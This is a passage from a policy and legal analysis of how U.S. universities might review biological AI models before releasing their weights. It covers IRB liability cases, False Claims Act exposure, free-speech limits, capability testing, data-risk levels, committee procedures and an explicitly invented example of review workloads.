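Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described two quieter decisions to the National Academies workshop. An editor at *Science* received a paper on gene drives, which can spread a genetic trait through a wild population, and had no policy for handling it. She consulted several experts, including federal law enforcement, and decided to limit what the journal published. An editor at *Nature* considered the risks of a paper on yeast that makes opiates and decided not to limit it. Oye thought such conversations between editors and authors work reasonably well if both are trustworthy.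 His examples show that partial publication is possible when the sensitive part is small and nobody has to run a system for sharing it. Model weights are harder to edit this way because dangerous content can't simply be cut from them as it can from a paper.

A few cases can still prove that something is possible. The H5N1 dispute shows that a project can have biosafety approval and still produce results that alarm a national panel. The Ekins paper shows that a capable scientist can miss an obvious misuse of his own software. A university can't estimate from these cases how often such problems occur, or how many of its own models would cause trouble.

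The lack of any known disaster after a release is weak evidence that the release was safe. Suppose each release of some kind of model has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe. There would still be a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that a hundred releases led to none, and by then most people would have concluded that such models were safe. Some misuse may also go unnoticed, or be impossible to trace to a particular model.

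Later advances can also make information dangerous that seemed low-risk when it came out, Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins told the workshop, according to the National Academies. One example is the NSABB's first case, two papers on recreating the 1918 flu virus, which the board recommended publishing in full in 2005. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair during the H5N1 dispute, said in 2012 that he wished it had taken longer to decide. No disaster had followed, but he had come to think that the decision raised many of the same issues as H5N1 and that the board had set a precedent with too little thought.

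## Who is legally responsible for a committee's approval

People hurt in an approved study usually sue the researchers and their university, and seldom the committee. Hoffman and Berg give several reasons in *The Suitability of IRB Liability*. Some lawyers don't know what an institutional review board (IRB) does. Suing the board may not increase the compensation, because the university's insurance probably covers it already. Board members may also testify more helpfully if nobody is suing them. The few cases that discuss a board's role show how courts treat its approval.

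### Lawsuits over approved studies

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died in 1999 in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. His family sued on the grounds that researchers owe a participant reasonable care and an honest account of the risks. The family didn't sue the IRB. The university settled in 2000 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether anyone had breached a duty. The federal government separately claimed that reports on the trial had misstated its results, and the university paid about $517,000 in 2005 to settle that claim.

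*Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* produced a ruling on duty. To test cheaper ways of dealing with lead paint, the institute, which is associated with Johns Hopkins University, had landlords partially repair houses in Baltimore and encouraged them to rent to families with young children. It measured the lead in the children's blood over two years. Two families sued, saying the institute had failed to warn them in time about lead it found in their homes. The trial court ruled that the researchers owed the children no legal duty.

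Maryland's highest court disagreed. In *Ericka Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc*, Cathell (2001) wrote for the court that such research normally creates a special relationship between researcher and participant, and that the parents' signed consents were contracts. Either the relationship or the contract could create a duty. The court sent both cases back to the trial court without awarding anything, and noted that the families might still fail to prove any damages.

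Nobody had sued the IRB, but the court criticised it severely. Federal rules restrict research on children who stand to gain nothing from it, and the study included a comparison group of children in modern housing. The board suggested that the consent forms describe these children as benefiting, because they would learn whether safe housing alone kept their lead levels acceptable. Cathell thought this helped the researchers get round a safety rule, and he called IRBs "in-house organs" that weren't objective enough. The board's approval didn't protect the institute, and the court quoted the board's letter to show what was wrong with the study.

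In *Robertson v. McGee*, eighteen plaintiffs sued 22 defendants, including 12 members of the institutional review board, over a melanoma vaccine trial at the University of Oklahoma's Tulsa campus. Twenty-six of the 96 patients died, but they had already been seriously ill, and News On 6's *University research suspended after government raises patient concerns* reported no indication that the vaccine had killed them. One plaintiff, Dawanna Robertson, alleged that officials hadn't properly told her about possible side effects, according to News On 6 (2000). Federal regulators found that the board's chair had retroactively approved changes to the study without a vote of the full board, and that the board's continuing review was inadequate.

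A federal court dismissed the case in January 2002 because the research regulations don't give private people a right to sue. With no question of federal law to decide, the court never ruled on whether the members had been careless. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Alan Milstein, says in Relias Media's *IRB members face individual lawsuits* that the university settled the claims against the members. The university declined to comment.

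Meyer (2014) reported in *Update on Litigation in Looney v. Moore (SUPPORT Trial Class Action)* that parents whose premature babies took part in a trial of oxygen treatment sued an IRB's director, chair and other members. A federal judge threw out the suit because the parents hadn't shown that taking part in the study had injured their children, according to the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences' *A Court Decision, and More Debate, About Research Risks, Informed Consent*.

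In one of these disputes, participants in cancer trials led by the oncologist Anil Potti sued him and Duke University for fraud and negligence, because the trials relied on discredited statistical work about how tumours respond to chemotherapy. Duke settled (Vence, *Duke Settles Negligence Suit*). But the plaintiffs were patients in Duke's own trials, so they had a relationship with the university that the victim of a misused AI model would not have with the university that released it.

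### What people sign under the 2026 dual-use policy

Under the July 2026 dual-use policy, a university can be penalised for what it told the government, even if nobody is harmed. The university has to vouch for the lead researcher's attestation about dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, and a designated official certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. The government monitors compliance "under penalty of law". The policy doesn't specify which law, but knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is already a crime.

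The policy doesn't require members of the local review committee to sign any of these statements. Wain-Hobson is only partly right to conclude that the policy puts responsibility squarely on the lead researcher, because the U.S. Government also says an agency may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's.

An agency can cut off a violator's current funding immediately and bar the violator from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy specifically mentions deliberately false negative attestations, but researchers who fail to recognise and report unexpected DGOF research face the same penalties. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that the penalties aren't automatic. A five-year ban would be ruinous for a large medical school, so agencies will probably reserve it for flagrant cases.

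The national review panel doesn't have to audit any negative attestations. Even if it audited the maximum of 25% a year, chosen at random, a false attestation would have a 75% chance of escaping that year's audit. Auditors who read only the paperwork would probably miss a project that its researchers had described misleadingly, even if its attestation were selected.

NIH's August 2026 draft policy would require signed assurances in biosafety too. A senior official would promise in writing that the institution will comply. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. This would replace the current system, in which institutions register their biosafety committees and update the registration annually.

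### How a wrong attestation becomes a money claim

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover money from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Under the Act, "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not an honest mistake. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay.

Under the dual-use policy, agencies must add a term to their life sciences awards by mid-January 2027 requiring universities that accept them to confirm that compliance with the policy is material to payment. If a university then requests grant money knowing that the attestation behind the grant was false, the request may be a false claim. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. In a 2012 case involving Cornell's medical college, a federal appeals court treated the grant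 payments as the loss. On that approach, a false attestation on a $2 million grant could cost $6 million before penalties.

A private person can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the proceeds, so a disgruntled laboratory technician may threaten a dishonest researcher more than auditors do. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used falsified data to obtain federal grants. The former employee who brought the case received $33.75 million.

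The clause won't make every error grounds for liability. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that a requirement isn't material just because the government labels it so, and a judge would also consider whether the government usually refuses to pay over such violations. A July 2026 client alert from the law firm Butler Snow lists the clause's precise reach among the policy's open questions. Committees are harder to hold liable than universities because, as Hoffman and Berg note, an IRB doesn't submit grant claims itself. A plaintiff would probably have to show that the board knew of a violation or rubber-stamped the study.

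None of this currently deters a risky model release. The protein-design group can truthfully attest that its computational project isn't DGOF research, even if the model turns out to be good at designing toxins. That would change if a funding agency made pre-release review a condition of its grants. A researcher who secretly uploaded the weights and kept taking the grant money could then expose the university to liability for a false claim. Any attestation would have to cover checkable facts, such as whether the group trained on viral sequences. A statement that the model is "safe" is closer to an opinion, and it would be hard to prove that the signer knew it was false.

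### Suing over a misused model

Suppose a university committee approves the open-weight release of the protein-design model, and three years later a stranger uses it to design a toxin and poisons several people. A victim who sued the university for negligence would have to prove that the university owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury.

Proving a duty of care would be the first obstacle, because the victim never signed a consent form or met the researchers. The closest precedent is a later case about the Baltimore lead study. Ashley Partlow was five, too old to take part, but she lived in one of the houses with her two-year-old sister, who was a participant. In *Kennedy Krieger Inst., Inc. v. Partlow* (2018), Maryland's highest court held that the institute owed Ashley a duty too. Judge Watts, writing for the court, weighed factors such as the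 foreseeability of harm, moral blame, the burden on the defendant and the availability of insurance. She said the ruling didn't create an "indeterminate class" of potential plaintiffs, because the institute knew that Ashley lived there.

A misused model could harm anyone in the world, so liability for releasing one would be open-ended, which the court wanted to avoid. Even Ashley's much stronger claim succeeded by only four votes to three (Stikeleather, 2018, *Partlow Decision Shows That Maryland Closely Guards Scope of Tort Defendants’ Duty*). American courts are also reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime. California's *Tarasoff* decision of 1976 held a psychotherapist responsible after his patient killed a woman the patient had threatened, but the therapist knew the patient, while a university doesn't know who downloads a public file.

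The victim's best reply is that the university published the tool, which goes beyond failing to prevent a crime. Courts sometimes find a duty when a defendant's own act makes someone else's crime easier. Under managed access, a university that vets its users knows more about them, so a victim could more easily argue that it should have spotted a dangerous one. But careful vetting is also good evidence that the university took reasonable care, so this legal risk is a poor reason to prefer open release.

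The committee's records could make foreseeability easier to prove. If its minutes discuss toxin design and then record an approval, the victim's lawyer will quote them. Nearly all states keep medical peer review records out of court. An Illinois court extended this protection to an IRB, but a federal court in Minnesota refused to. It's unclear whether any such law would cover a committee that reviews AI models. A committee that avoided awkward subjects to keep them out of its minutes would be worse at its job, and it could still lose a lawsuit if a reasonable committee would have raised them.

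Breach would be hard to prove without an accepted standard for reviewing model weights. Hoffman and Berg expect this to be difficult even for IRBs, which have detailed regulations to follow. They ask, for instance, whether a court should hold a lay member to the same standard as a specialist.

Causation is probably the greatest obstacle to a civil claim, because the victim must show that the harm more likely than not would not have happened without the release. Suppose a poisoner had a 10% chance of succeeding without the model and a 15% chance with it. The release raised the risk by half, but only a third of successful poisonings (5 of every 15) would be due to it, so the victim would lose. The victim could win on such figures alone only if the model more than doubled the poisoner's chance of success. The victim would also have to show that the committee's decision affected the outcome,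 which is difficult if a similar model was already public. Finally, the university would argue that the poisoner's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation.

A delay between approval and injury wouldn't necessarily defeat a negligence claim, since the time limit for suing often runs from the injury. But by then, committee members may have left and records may have gone missing. Overall, a negligence suit over released weights looks unlikely to succeed, so the threat of one is a weak reason for a committee to be careful.

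### Indemnity, insurance and state universities

Committee members would still want to know who pays for their defence, because even a hopeless suit costs money. A university can indemnify them by promising to cover their legal costs and any damages. Milstein told Relias Media that IRB members often don't fit the categories of standard insurance, such as malpractice cover and directors' liability. Outside members are the most exposed because they aren't employees, and state law may limit how far a public institution can indemnify them. A committee that relied on experts from other universities would have to settle how they would be covered before recruiting anyone.

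An IRB can ask the company sponsoring a drug trial to indemnify the board's members, but a university releasing a free AI model often has no such sponsor. Insurance may also lapse before anyone sues, because many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. A policy bought for an approval in 2027 might not pay for a suit in 2032.

State universities have an extra defence, because a state can't normally be sued without its consent. Each state decides how much of this immunity to give up. Texas, for example, allows some suits over injuries caused by the use of tangible property. A Texas appeals court held that the University of Texas's M.D. Anderson Cancer Center wasn't immune from a suit over a patient's death in a clinical trial, according to the Southeast Texas Record's *Justices keep M.D. Anderson locked in med-mal over clinical trial death*. The parties had disputed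 whether the case involved negligent use of tangible property. A file of model weights is less likely to count as tangible property, since the Texas Supreme Court held in 1994 that the information in medical records isn't tangible.

State universities also have some protection from the False Claims Act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that private whistleblowers can't use it to sue a state. That ruling generally covers state universities, but it doesn't protect individual employees. A state university and a private one could therefore approve the same model equally carelessly, and only the private one would face much legal risk. A funding penalty would treat them more equally.

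### Refusal out of caution and approval by formality

Critics predict that legal responsibility will make committees either too strict or too superficial. Hoffman and Berg compare the first danger to defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves. A nervous board might keep demanding reassurance or refuse sound research. A committee reviewing AI models would have the same temptation, because people may blame it for a bad release but will rarely notice the benefits of a model it blocked.

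There is little evidence that this happens. John Isidor, who ran a commercial IRB, told Relias Media that one potential member had declined to serve because of liability. That suggests recruitment could suffer, but it is a single case. Nobody seems to have measured whether boards rejected more studies after the Tulsa lawsuit.

There is more evidence that boards approve research as a formality, though liability may not be the cause. Hoffman and Berg cite an early national survey in which boards asked for changes to only a quarter of research plans, nearly always in the consent form. They also cite a 1998 report by federal inspectors that an average board meeting lasted two and a half hours and handled 91 items, including 18 new studies, which is about 100 seconds per item. Overwork explains this better than fear of lawsuits does, but a board that expected a lawsuit might well use that time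 to make sure the file looked complete.

Under the 2026 policy, the penalties are for wrongly answering "no", so a cautious researcher should answer "maybe". But "maybe" leads to a risk assessment and a wait for the national panel, which also gives researchers a strong incentive to find wording that justifies "no". Butler Snow advises universities not to treat these classifications as "routine administrative checkboxes", presumably because it expects some to do so.

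Penalties can also improve behaviour. After the Texas A&M case, other universities began to report accidents that they might previously have ignored. They had a specific duty to report within seven days, and a breach was easy to prove. A duty to release only safe models would be much vaguer. A model committee seems more likely to approve too easily than to refuse too often, because there is little chance of a successful lawsuit and eager colleagues are waiting for an answer.

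### The free-speech objection

A law requiring approval before publication might also be unconstitutional. The First Amendment makes American courts especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would harm national security. The law professor Philip Hamburger has similarly called IRBs a new form of censorship. His argument applies more directly to a committee on model releases, because the committee would control what researchers publish, while an IRB mainly controls what they do to people.

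The First Amendment restricts governments, including state universities, but not private universities acting on their own initiative. Stanford could therefore adopt a review rule with less legal risk than the University of California could. If a federal law forced Stanford to adopt the rule, the First Amendment objection would apply there too.

The government can attach conditions to its grants, and researchers who dislike them can turn down the money. The NIH Guidelines and the 2026 policy both work this way, but the courts limit such conditions. In 1991 a federal court struck down a clause in an NIH research contract that required Stanford to get approval before publishing preliminary findings. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government may not use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. A review condition is therefore easier to defend if it covers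 only models built with the grant than if it covers every model on campus, though the broader condition would catch more risky releases.

Another reply is that weights are a working tool. Most users download them to run them, and hardly anyone reads the billions of numbers the way people read source code to learn how a program works. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on posting software that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that computer code is speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code does, as long as the restriction doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. The same reasoning could support reviewing the weights while leaving the group free to publish its paper. The reply isn't conclusive, because researchers do study weights to understand how models work, and the group might argue that the file is part of its scientific results.

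If a court did treat the review as censorship, a model committee with no deadline or way to appeal to a court would be hard to defend, especially if it took months, as the veterans' clinics did over one observational study. The Supreme Court held in 1965 that a state film censor must decide quickly and that a court must be able to review a refusal promptly.

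## What a review of model weights before release would need

Researchers and policy groups have proposed controls on what dangerous biological models can do, on their training data, on the projects that produce them and on access to the finished weights. None of these proposals gives a university a full procedure for deciding whether to publish weights, but each supplies something a review would need.

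### Judging a model by what it can do

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), ask what an AI model would have to do to help cause each of the harmful outcomes in the US dual-use policies. An earlier version, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), gives examples. A model could help weaken immunity by designing viral variants that existing immunity doesn't stop, and a language model could help recreate an extinct agent by coaching a user through the laboratory work. By 2025 scientists had fully achieved and tested only one of the listed capabilities, the design of immune-evading variants.

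Pannu and colleagues would test for capabilities like these rather than knowledge of particular pathogens, because pathogen lists miss new threats and can make people less watchful. They would start with capabilities that could help cause a pandemic, since a virus can keep spreading while a toxin harms only the people exposed to it. The protein-design model's ability to design toxins would therefore get less attention than another model's ability to predict how a virus spreads. A university might still want to stop the release of a model that helps poisoners, but each harm the university adds to its review means more tests.

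They also want the threshold for unacceptable risk, and the response to it, fixed before testing. Otherwise a group could see a worrying score and then decide that it isn't so bad. But they don't propose any thresholds for biological models, and they say that the tests themselves still need developing. A committee could therefore use their list to decide what to ask about, but not when to refuse a release.

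The National Academies recommend that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute watch the whole field using an "if-then" strategy, in which a specific advance triggers a specific check. If scientists establish clear links between viral sequences and virulence, evaluators should test whether models can predict or design virulence. If a model can reliably generate a new virus that replicates, evaluators should assess whether it could help someone build a weapon. The strategy would help a committee see when an old decision is out of date, but it doesn't oblige any developer to wait.

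### Sorting the training data by risk

Bloomfield and colleagues would sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what a model might learn from it.

| Level | Data | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
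| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and virulence, for viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than natural strains, from viral families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would use a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved users can run code on the data but can't remove the data. The system would also bar them from exporting the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data, so the rules would rule out open release of those models before training began.

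The levels have three gaps that matter for reviewing models. They apply only to newly created data, so a group could still train on anything already public. All the examples concern viruses, which leaves data on toxins at level 0. The levels are also based on the assumption that a model learns dangerous skills mainly from data on what viruses do, such as how well a mutant escapes antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this approach proved general.

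Even so, the levels could help a committee choose which models to review, because developers can report their data before anyone tests the model. The levels would be less useful for deciding what to do with a model.

### Reviewing projects and limiting access

In *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposes that Congress extend federal dual-use oversight to in silico research and to private companies. The center considers the present risks low and wants the law to cover only capabilities that could lead to a global mass-casualty event. This would close the gap in the July 2026 policy, which does not cover most purely computational work. But if Congress simply extended that policy, reviewers would have to judge model weights by definitions written for experiments on organisms.

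Rivera (2025) proposes a better approach in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper for the engineering biology consortium EBRC. The White House science office would write a narrow definition of in silico pathogen research for this purpose. Projects that met the definition would need an institutional review before funding and capability tests before deployment. The 2026 policy includes neither requirement.

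A review could base its paperwork on the form in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, which Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) designed for RAND's own research on biological threats. Researchers fill in the first part alongside their proposal, usually in under 30 minutes. The second part takes about an hour and is due within eight weeks of starting the project, and no later than its midpoint. Researchers repeat both parts at the end of the project. Reviewers score likelihood and impact on five-point scales and use a grid to place the project in one of four risk groups, from no risk to critical.

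The timing of the form is more useful to a university than the scoring grid, which looks more precise than it is. Two reviewers who disagree about whether a model is "likely" to help an attacker will put it in different groups. Atanda and colleagues tested the questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND projects but did not report whether different reviewers gave the same scores. They also limited the framework to information, excluding technologies and products, although model weights are arguably both information and a product.

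Özcan and colleagues propose tiered openness for general models. Most models would stay open, while those above a safety threshold would go only to researchers with checked credentials, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other users could run the model in a sandbox, an isolated system that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, so a committee couldn't apply the tiers yet.

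Rivera thinks managed access is the wrong control for today's biological models. Most academic groups can't afford the servers, and they aren't equipped to judge which applicants are trustworthy. Experts also haven't agreed on which threats the restrictions should prevent. These are good reasons not to make managed access the default, but they are less persuasive for the rare model that fails a capability test, where the alternative may be no release at all.

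### Which models to review

A review first needs a trigger, a rule that decides which models must be reviewed. A threshold based on training computation is easy to apply but works badly for biological models. A 2023 presidential order, since revoked, required reports on models trained mainly on biological data using more than 10²³ computing operations. As Rivera points out, AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins, took 1.38 × 10²³ operations and would have been covered. RFdiffusion designs new proteins, which is arguably riskier, but it would not have been covered because it took less than a six-hundredth as much computing.

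A short form would work better. It could ask:

- whether the group used level 2, 3 or 4 data, or measurements of how toxins work
- whether anyone could use the model to design or predict one of the traits on Pannu and colleagues' list
- whether the developers know of any other reason for concern

Level 1 would be too broad for the question about data. Public protein databases include viral proteins, so nearly every general protein model would qualify. The protein-design group could answer no to that question, but it would have to answer yes or "unsure" to the question about use, because its users choose a new protein's function.

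The trigger for reviewing model weights can follow the pattern of the 2012–2024 dual-use policies, which began with a quick check against a list and then looked more closely at outcomes. The NIH Guidelines and the Common Rule don't help here because they are triggered by physical molecules and human subjects, respectively.

### What the developers must state

A group whose model meets the trigger would then write a longer statement. It should give facts that others can check: the sources of the training data, what the group removed, which tests it ran, who already has the weights and which public model is most similar. The RAND form and Stanford's one-page statement are better templates than a biosafety committee's registration document, which is a poor fit because it describes a single experiment.

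Developers should complete the short form with the grant proposal, when risky data is still easy to leave out, and again before uploading the weights, in case their plans have changed.

On the RAND form, a researcher who answers no to the opening question skips the rest of the first part. This saves time on harmless projects, but researchers who have never thought about misuse, like Sean Ekins before his toxic-molecule paper, are the most likely to answer no incorrectly. A few examples printed beside the question would help them.

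### Testing the model

The three kinds of committee judge written plans, so none of them has a procedure for testing a model. At EvolutionaryScale, staff test a protein model and outside experts then assess the results, which is closer to what a university would need.

Testers would have to fine-tune the model as well as run it. Developers of the original Evo model left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data, but within a few weeks of its release other scientists had fine-tuned it on such viruses, according to Pannu and colleagues. Members of the group behind the Biosecurity Data Levels later did the same to Evo 2. The fine-tuned version was better than the original at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. A committee that tested only the released weights would have underestimated what both models could do. Review committees should give testers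 a fixed budget and a few weeks to restore whatever the developers removed.

The usual scores for biological models don't measure danger directly. One common score compares a model's ranking of mutations with the ranking from laboratory experiments. A high score shows the model predicts well, but Rivera notes that the score is hard to translate into a level of risk. He would prefer tests of how much a model helps a non-expert design something hazardous, like the trials that compare people's performance with and without a language model. These tests cost more, and a university couldn't run one for every model.

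Testers also can't safely make a dangerous protein to check whether a model's design works. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which would use harmless stand-ins. Such a test might show that a model can redesign a harmless enzyme so that it still works but no longer resembles the original. Reviewers would still have to guess how well the model could do the same with toxins.

Test results also go out of date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 50 experts in June 2025. One of them pointed out that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022. A committee should therefore compare each new model with the best public model available that month, and test it with the software people are likely to use alongside it. A language model that runs a protein-design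 tool for a beginner may be riskier than either alone.

### Who reviews and what they may decide

A university's own staff could check the short forms, since this takes little expertise and they know who is working on what. Full reviews need skills that few campuses have, so groups of universities could share a committee. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for data, in which institutional or regional committees would check how researchers classify their data, and a new national board would write the rules and handle the most worrying cases. Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to be independent of both scientists and funders, which is sensible because NIH both paid for the H5N1 studies and managed the board that reviewed them.

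The single-IRB rule for multi-site studies is a usable template for a shared committee. The national panel in the 2026 dual-use policy may become a template for reviewing hard cases once it has a track record. An ordinary biosafety committee is the wrong template for a full review because its knowledge is mostly of local laboratories.

The committee should be able to choose between five decisions:

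- **Release.** The group publishes the weights.
- **Delay.** The group waits for a fixed time and a stated reason, such as letting other people prepare. One study that Rivera cites found that several popular programs for screening DNA orders missed more than 10% of dangerous sequences that AI had redesigned. The programs' developers then updated them. A few months' delay for a model that could exploit such a weakness might prevent real harm.
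- **Managed access.** Only approved users may run the model, preferably on a server that keeps the weights. NIH's All of Us programme, which links people's genomes to their medical histories, shows how to approve users without endless forms. A user's institution signs a contract, and the user takes training, passes an exam and accepts a code of conduct. After that, the user only has to describe each new project.
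- **Removal of data.** The group retrains the model without the riskiest material. This did little damage to the general performance of Evo and the open version of ESM3, but users can undo it if the weights are public.
- **Refusal.** The group may publish its paper but not the weights.

IRBs can require changes to a study and give written reasons when they reject one, which is a good pattern for decisions about releasing model weights. Managed access also needs a server, which no existing committee supplies. Rivera suggests that the Department of Energy's national laboratories host high-risk models for academic groups.

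### Deadlines, appeals and records

A model review would need deadlines. The Common Rule sets none for ethics boards, with poor results. The 2026 dual-use policy allows its national panel 90 days, which is too long for most AI research. Stanford's review of grant proposals takes one to two weeks. A model review could reasonably allow five working days for the short form and 30 days for a full review including tests.

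The rules also have to cover missed deadlines. It would be better to send overdue cases to the appeal panel, which would have its own short deadline, than to treat silence as approval or refusal. Automatic approval could let a dangerous model through because a reviewer was away, and automatic refusal could let a committee block research by doing nothing.

An IRB must let a rejected researcher respond, but usually only to the board that rejected the study. Bloomfield and colleagues think researchers should be able to appeal to a neutral body, and point to federal agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, whose decisions people can appeal to independent tribunals. As an example of what happens without appeals, they describe NIH's committees for access to human genetic data, which can take months and have drawn complaints from scientists that some decisions seem arbitrary. For models,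 three experts from universities outside the shared committee could hear appeals. They should see the test results and be able to order one more test, because otherwise the appeal would only repeat the original argument.

The public record of a review could follow NIH's 2025 rule on publishing biosafety minutes. The test results and technical reasons belong in a separate, confidential record. Pannu and colleagues recommend secure systems through which developers and governments can share biosecurity tests. With such a system, a committee could check whether another committee had already refused a model. Committees could also compare reviewers' predictions with what users later managed to do, which would eventually show whether the tests worked.

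### Reviewing again when tools improve

An IRB's yearly review is only partly useful here, because a model can become more dangerous at any time. The National Academies' if-then strategy is a better pattern. With each decision, a committee could record what would lead it to reconsider. For the protein-design model, this might be the publication of a large dataset on how toxins work, because a user could then fine-tune the model on it.

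A second review should be able to loosen restrictions as well as tighten them. If a company releases a more capable open-weight model, withholding the university's older one protects nobody, and the group should get permission to publish it without restarting the review process.

### An invented year of 400 releases

The following numbers are invented. Ten universities share a committee and together release 400 models a year, four of which are of real concern. Staff screen every release with the short form, which flags 80% of the worrying models and 5% of the harmless ones.

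On average, the form flags 3.2 of the four dangerous models and 19.8 (5%) of the 396 harmless ones. In a typical year, the committee therefore gets about 23 models to review in full, of which about three are dangerous, and about one dangerous model is released without full review. Only 14% of the flagged models are dangerous, even though the form correctly clears 95% of the harmless ones, because harmless models are so much more common.

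If a full review takes 40 hours, 23 reviews take 920 hours, roughly half a year's work for one person, compared with 16,000 hours for all 400 models. A narrower trigger could reduce the committee's work further. Suppose 100 of the 400 are biological models, including three of the four dangerous ones, and ten of those 100 used data on what viruses do, including two of the dangerous ones.

| Trigger | Dangerous models reviewed | Harmless models reviewed | Dangerous models missed | Hours of full review |
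| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screen all 400 releases | 3.2 | 19.8 | 0.8 | 920 |
| Screen only the 100 biological models | 2.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 290 |
| Fully review the ten models that used viral data, with no screen | 2 | 8 | 2 | 400 |

Screening only biological models cuts the reviewers' work by more than two-thirds but doubles the number of dangerous models they miss. Reviewing only the ten viral models needs no judgement from the screening staff but leaves half the dangerous models unreviewed. A more precise screening form would be better than either. If it still caught 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones, the committee could screen all 400 releases and spend only 286 hours on full reviews. Wording the questions carefully and revising them each year in light of the false flags would therefore be worth the time.

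The committee will also make mistakes in full reviews. If it gets one in ten wrong, it will hold back two harmless models a year and approve a dangerous one about every three years.

Random audits would add little protection. If the committee also reviewed 5% of the 377 models that the form had cleared, it would spend about 750 more hours and find a missed dangerous model about once in 25 years. Small-scale audits might still be worthwhile, because developers are more likely to answer carefully if they know someone may check.

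The example also supports sharing a committee. Working alone, each of the ten universities would do two or three full reviews a year and see a model of real concern about once every two and a half years. A shared committee would do 23 reviews a year, enough for its members to get some practice.

### Release through another institution or country

A group that expects a refusal could ask a co-author elsewhere to upload the weights. Within the United States, a single-review rule backed by grant conditions would prevent some of this, but it wouldn't reach companies or privately funded groups outside the arrangement. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues want their data rules to apply to all scientists, which would take an act of Congress.

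Getting other countries to adopt similar rules is a harder problem. Bloomfield and colleagues say their framework will work in the long run only if every nation with significant biological laboratories does so. They expect countries to agree, as governments have on some earlier biological threats, but this expectation seems optimistic for a technology that governments see as a source of national advantage.

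Withholding a useful model also encourages people to recreate it. Other researchers built OpenFold, an open recreation of AlphaFold2. When AlphaFold3's developers published their paper without the code, a group of scientists complained that others would waste time rebuilding the model.

A refusal by an American committee would often only delay a capability. The delay is still useful if defenders, such as the companies that screen DNA orders, could use the time. It is more useful for a model that depends on unusual laboratory data than for one that any competent team could rebuild from public sequences. Before refusing a release, a committee should estimate how long it would take others to copy the model. If they would need only a few weeks, refusal is probably pointless.

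### Delay to harmless research

In the hypothetical year, 20 harmless models wait up to 30 days for a full review. Most groups could accept that, since they often wait longer for a journal, but a delay matters much more in an emergency. The National Academies heard that vaccine researchers working on mpox couldn't use AlphaFold3 at first, because its developers had planned to block work on certain viruses. The researchers got access after several weeks. They were experts with an obvious good purpose, so less prominent groups would fare worse under a review with no quick way to correct mistakes.

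Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their data restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak. A model review could have a similar exception that gives outbreak researchers managed access within a day or two. It shouldn't automatically allow open release, because the weights would stay public after the outbreak ended.

False alarms can also erode support for a review. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of BioWatch, a US programme that monitors the air in cities for biological weapons. Harmless natural microbes often set it off, which reduced trust in the system. If 20 of every 23 flagged models turn out harmless, researchers may start to see the form as a nuisance and fill it out carelessly. The committee should tell them from the start that it will approve most flagged models.

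### Models that add little to what is public

For many models, the best argument against review is that people can already download a similar one. Pannu and colleagues agree that reviewers should consider how much a model adds to existing technology. The statement should therefore name the closest public model, and testers should run it and the new model on the same tasks. If the results are about the same, the committee should approve the release quickly, as it could have done with Apertus.

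Comparing each model only with the last one can miss large gains that build up over several releases. If ten releases in a row each make users 10% more capable than the one before, the tenth leaves them about 2.6 times as capable as they were at the start (1.1¹⁰), though no single release looked important. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because the committee would stop the first model to cross it, however small the last step was. However, once another developer has published a model above the threshold, refusing a similar one achieves little.

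The Center for Health Security's view that present risks are low supports keeping the review small more than it supports waiting, since a committee needs time to develop its tests and learn from its mistakes. A university could start with the short form and full reviews of a few models. It could refuse release only if a model crosses a threshold set in advance, which might not happen in the first few years.

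### General models that fit no biological list

A fine-tuned language model could help with fraud or hacking without meeting any biological definition. Pannu and colleagues' list covers language models only where they help with biology. If the committee relied on that list alone, it would miss the one general model of concern in the invented year.

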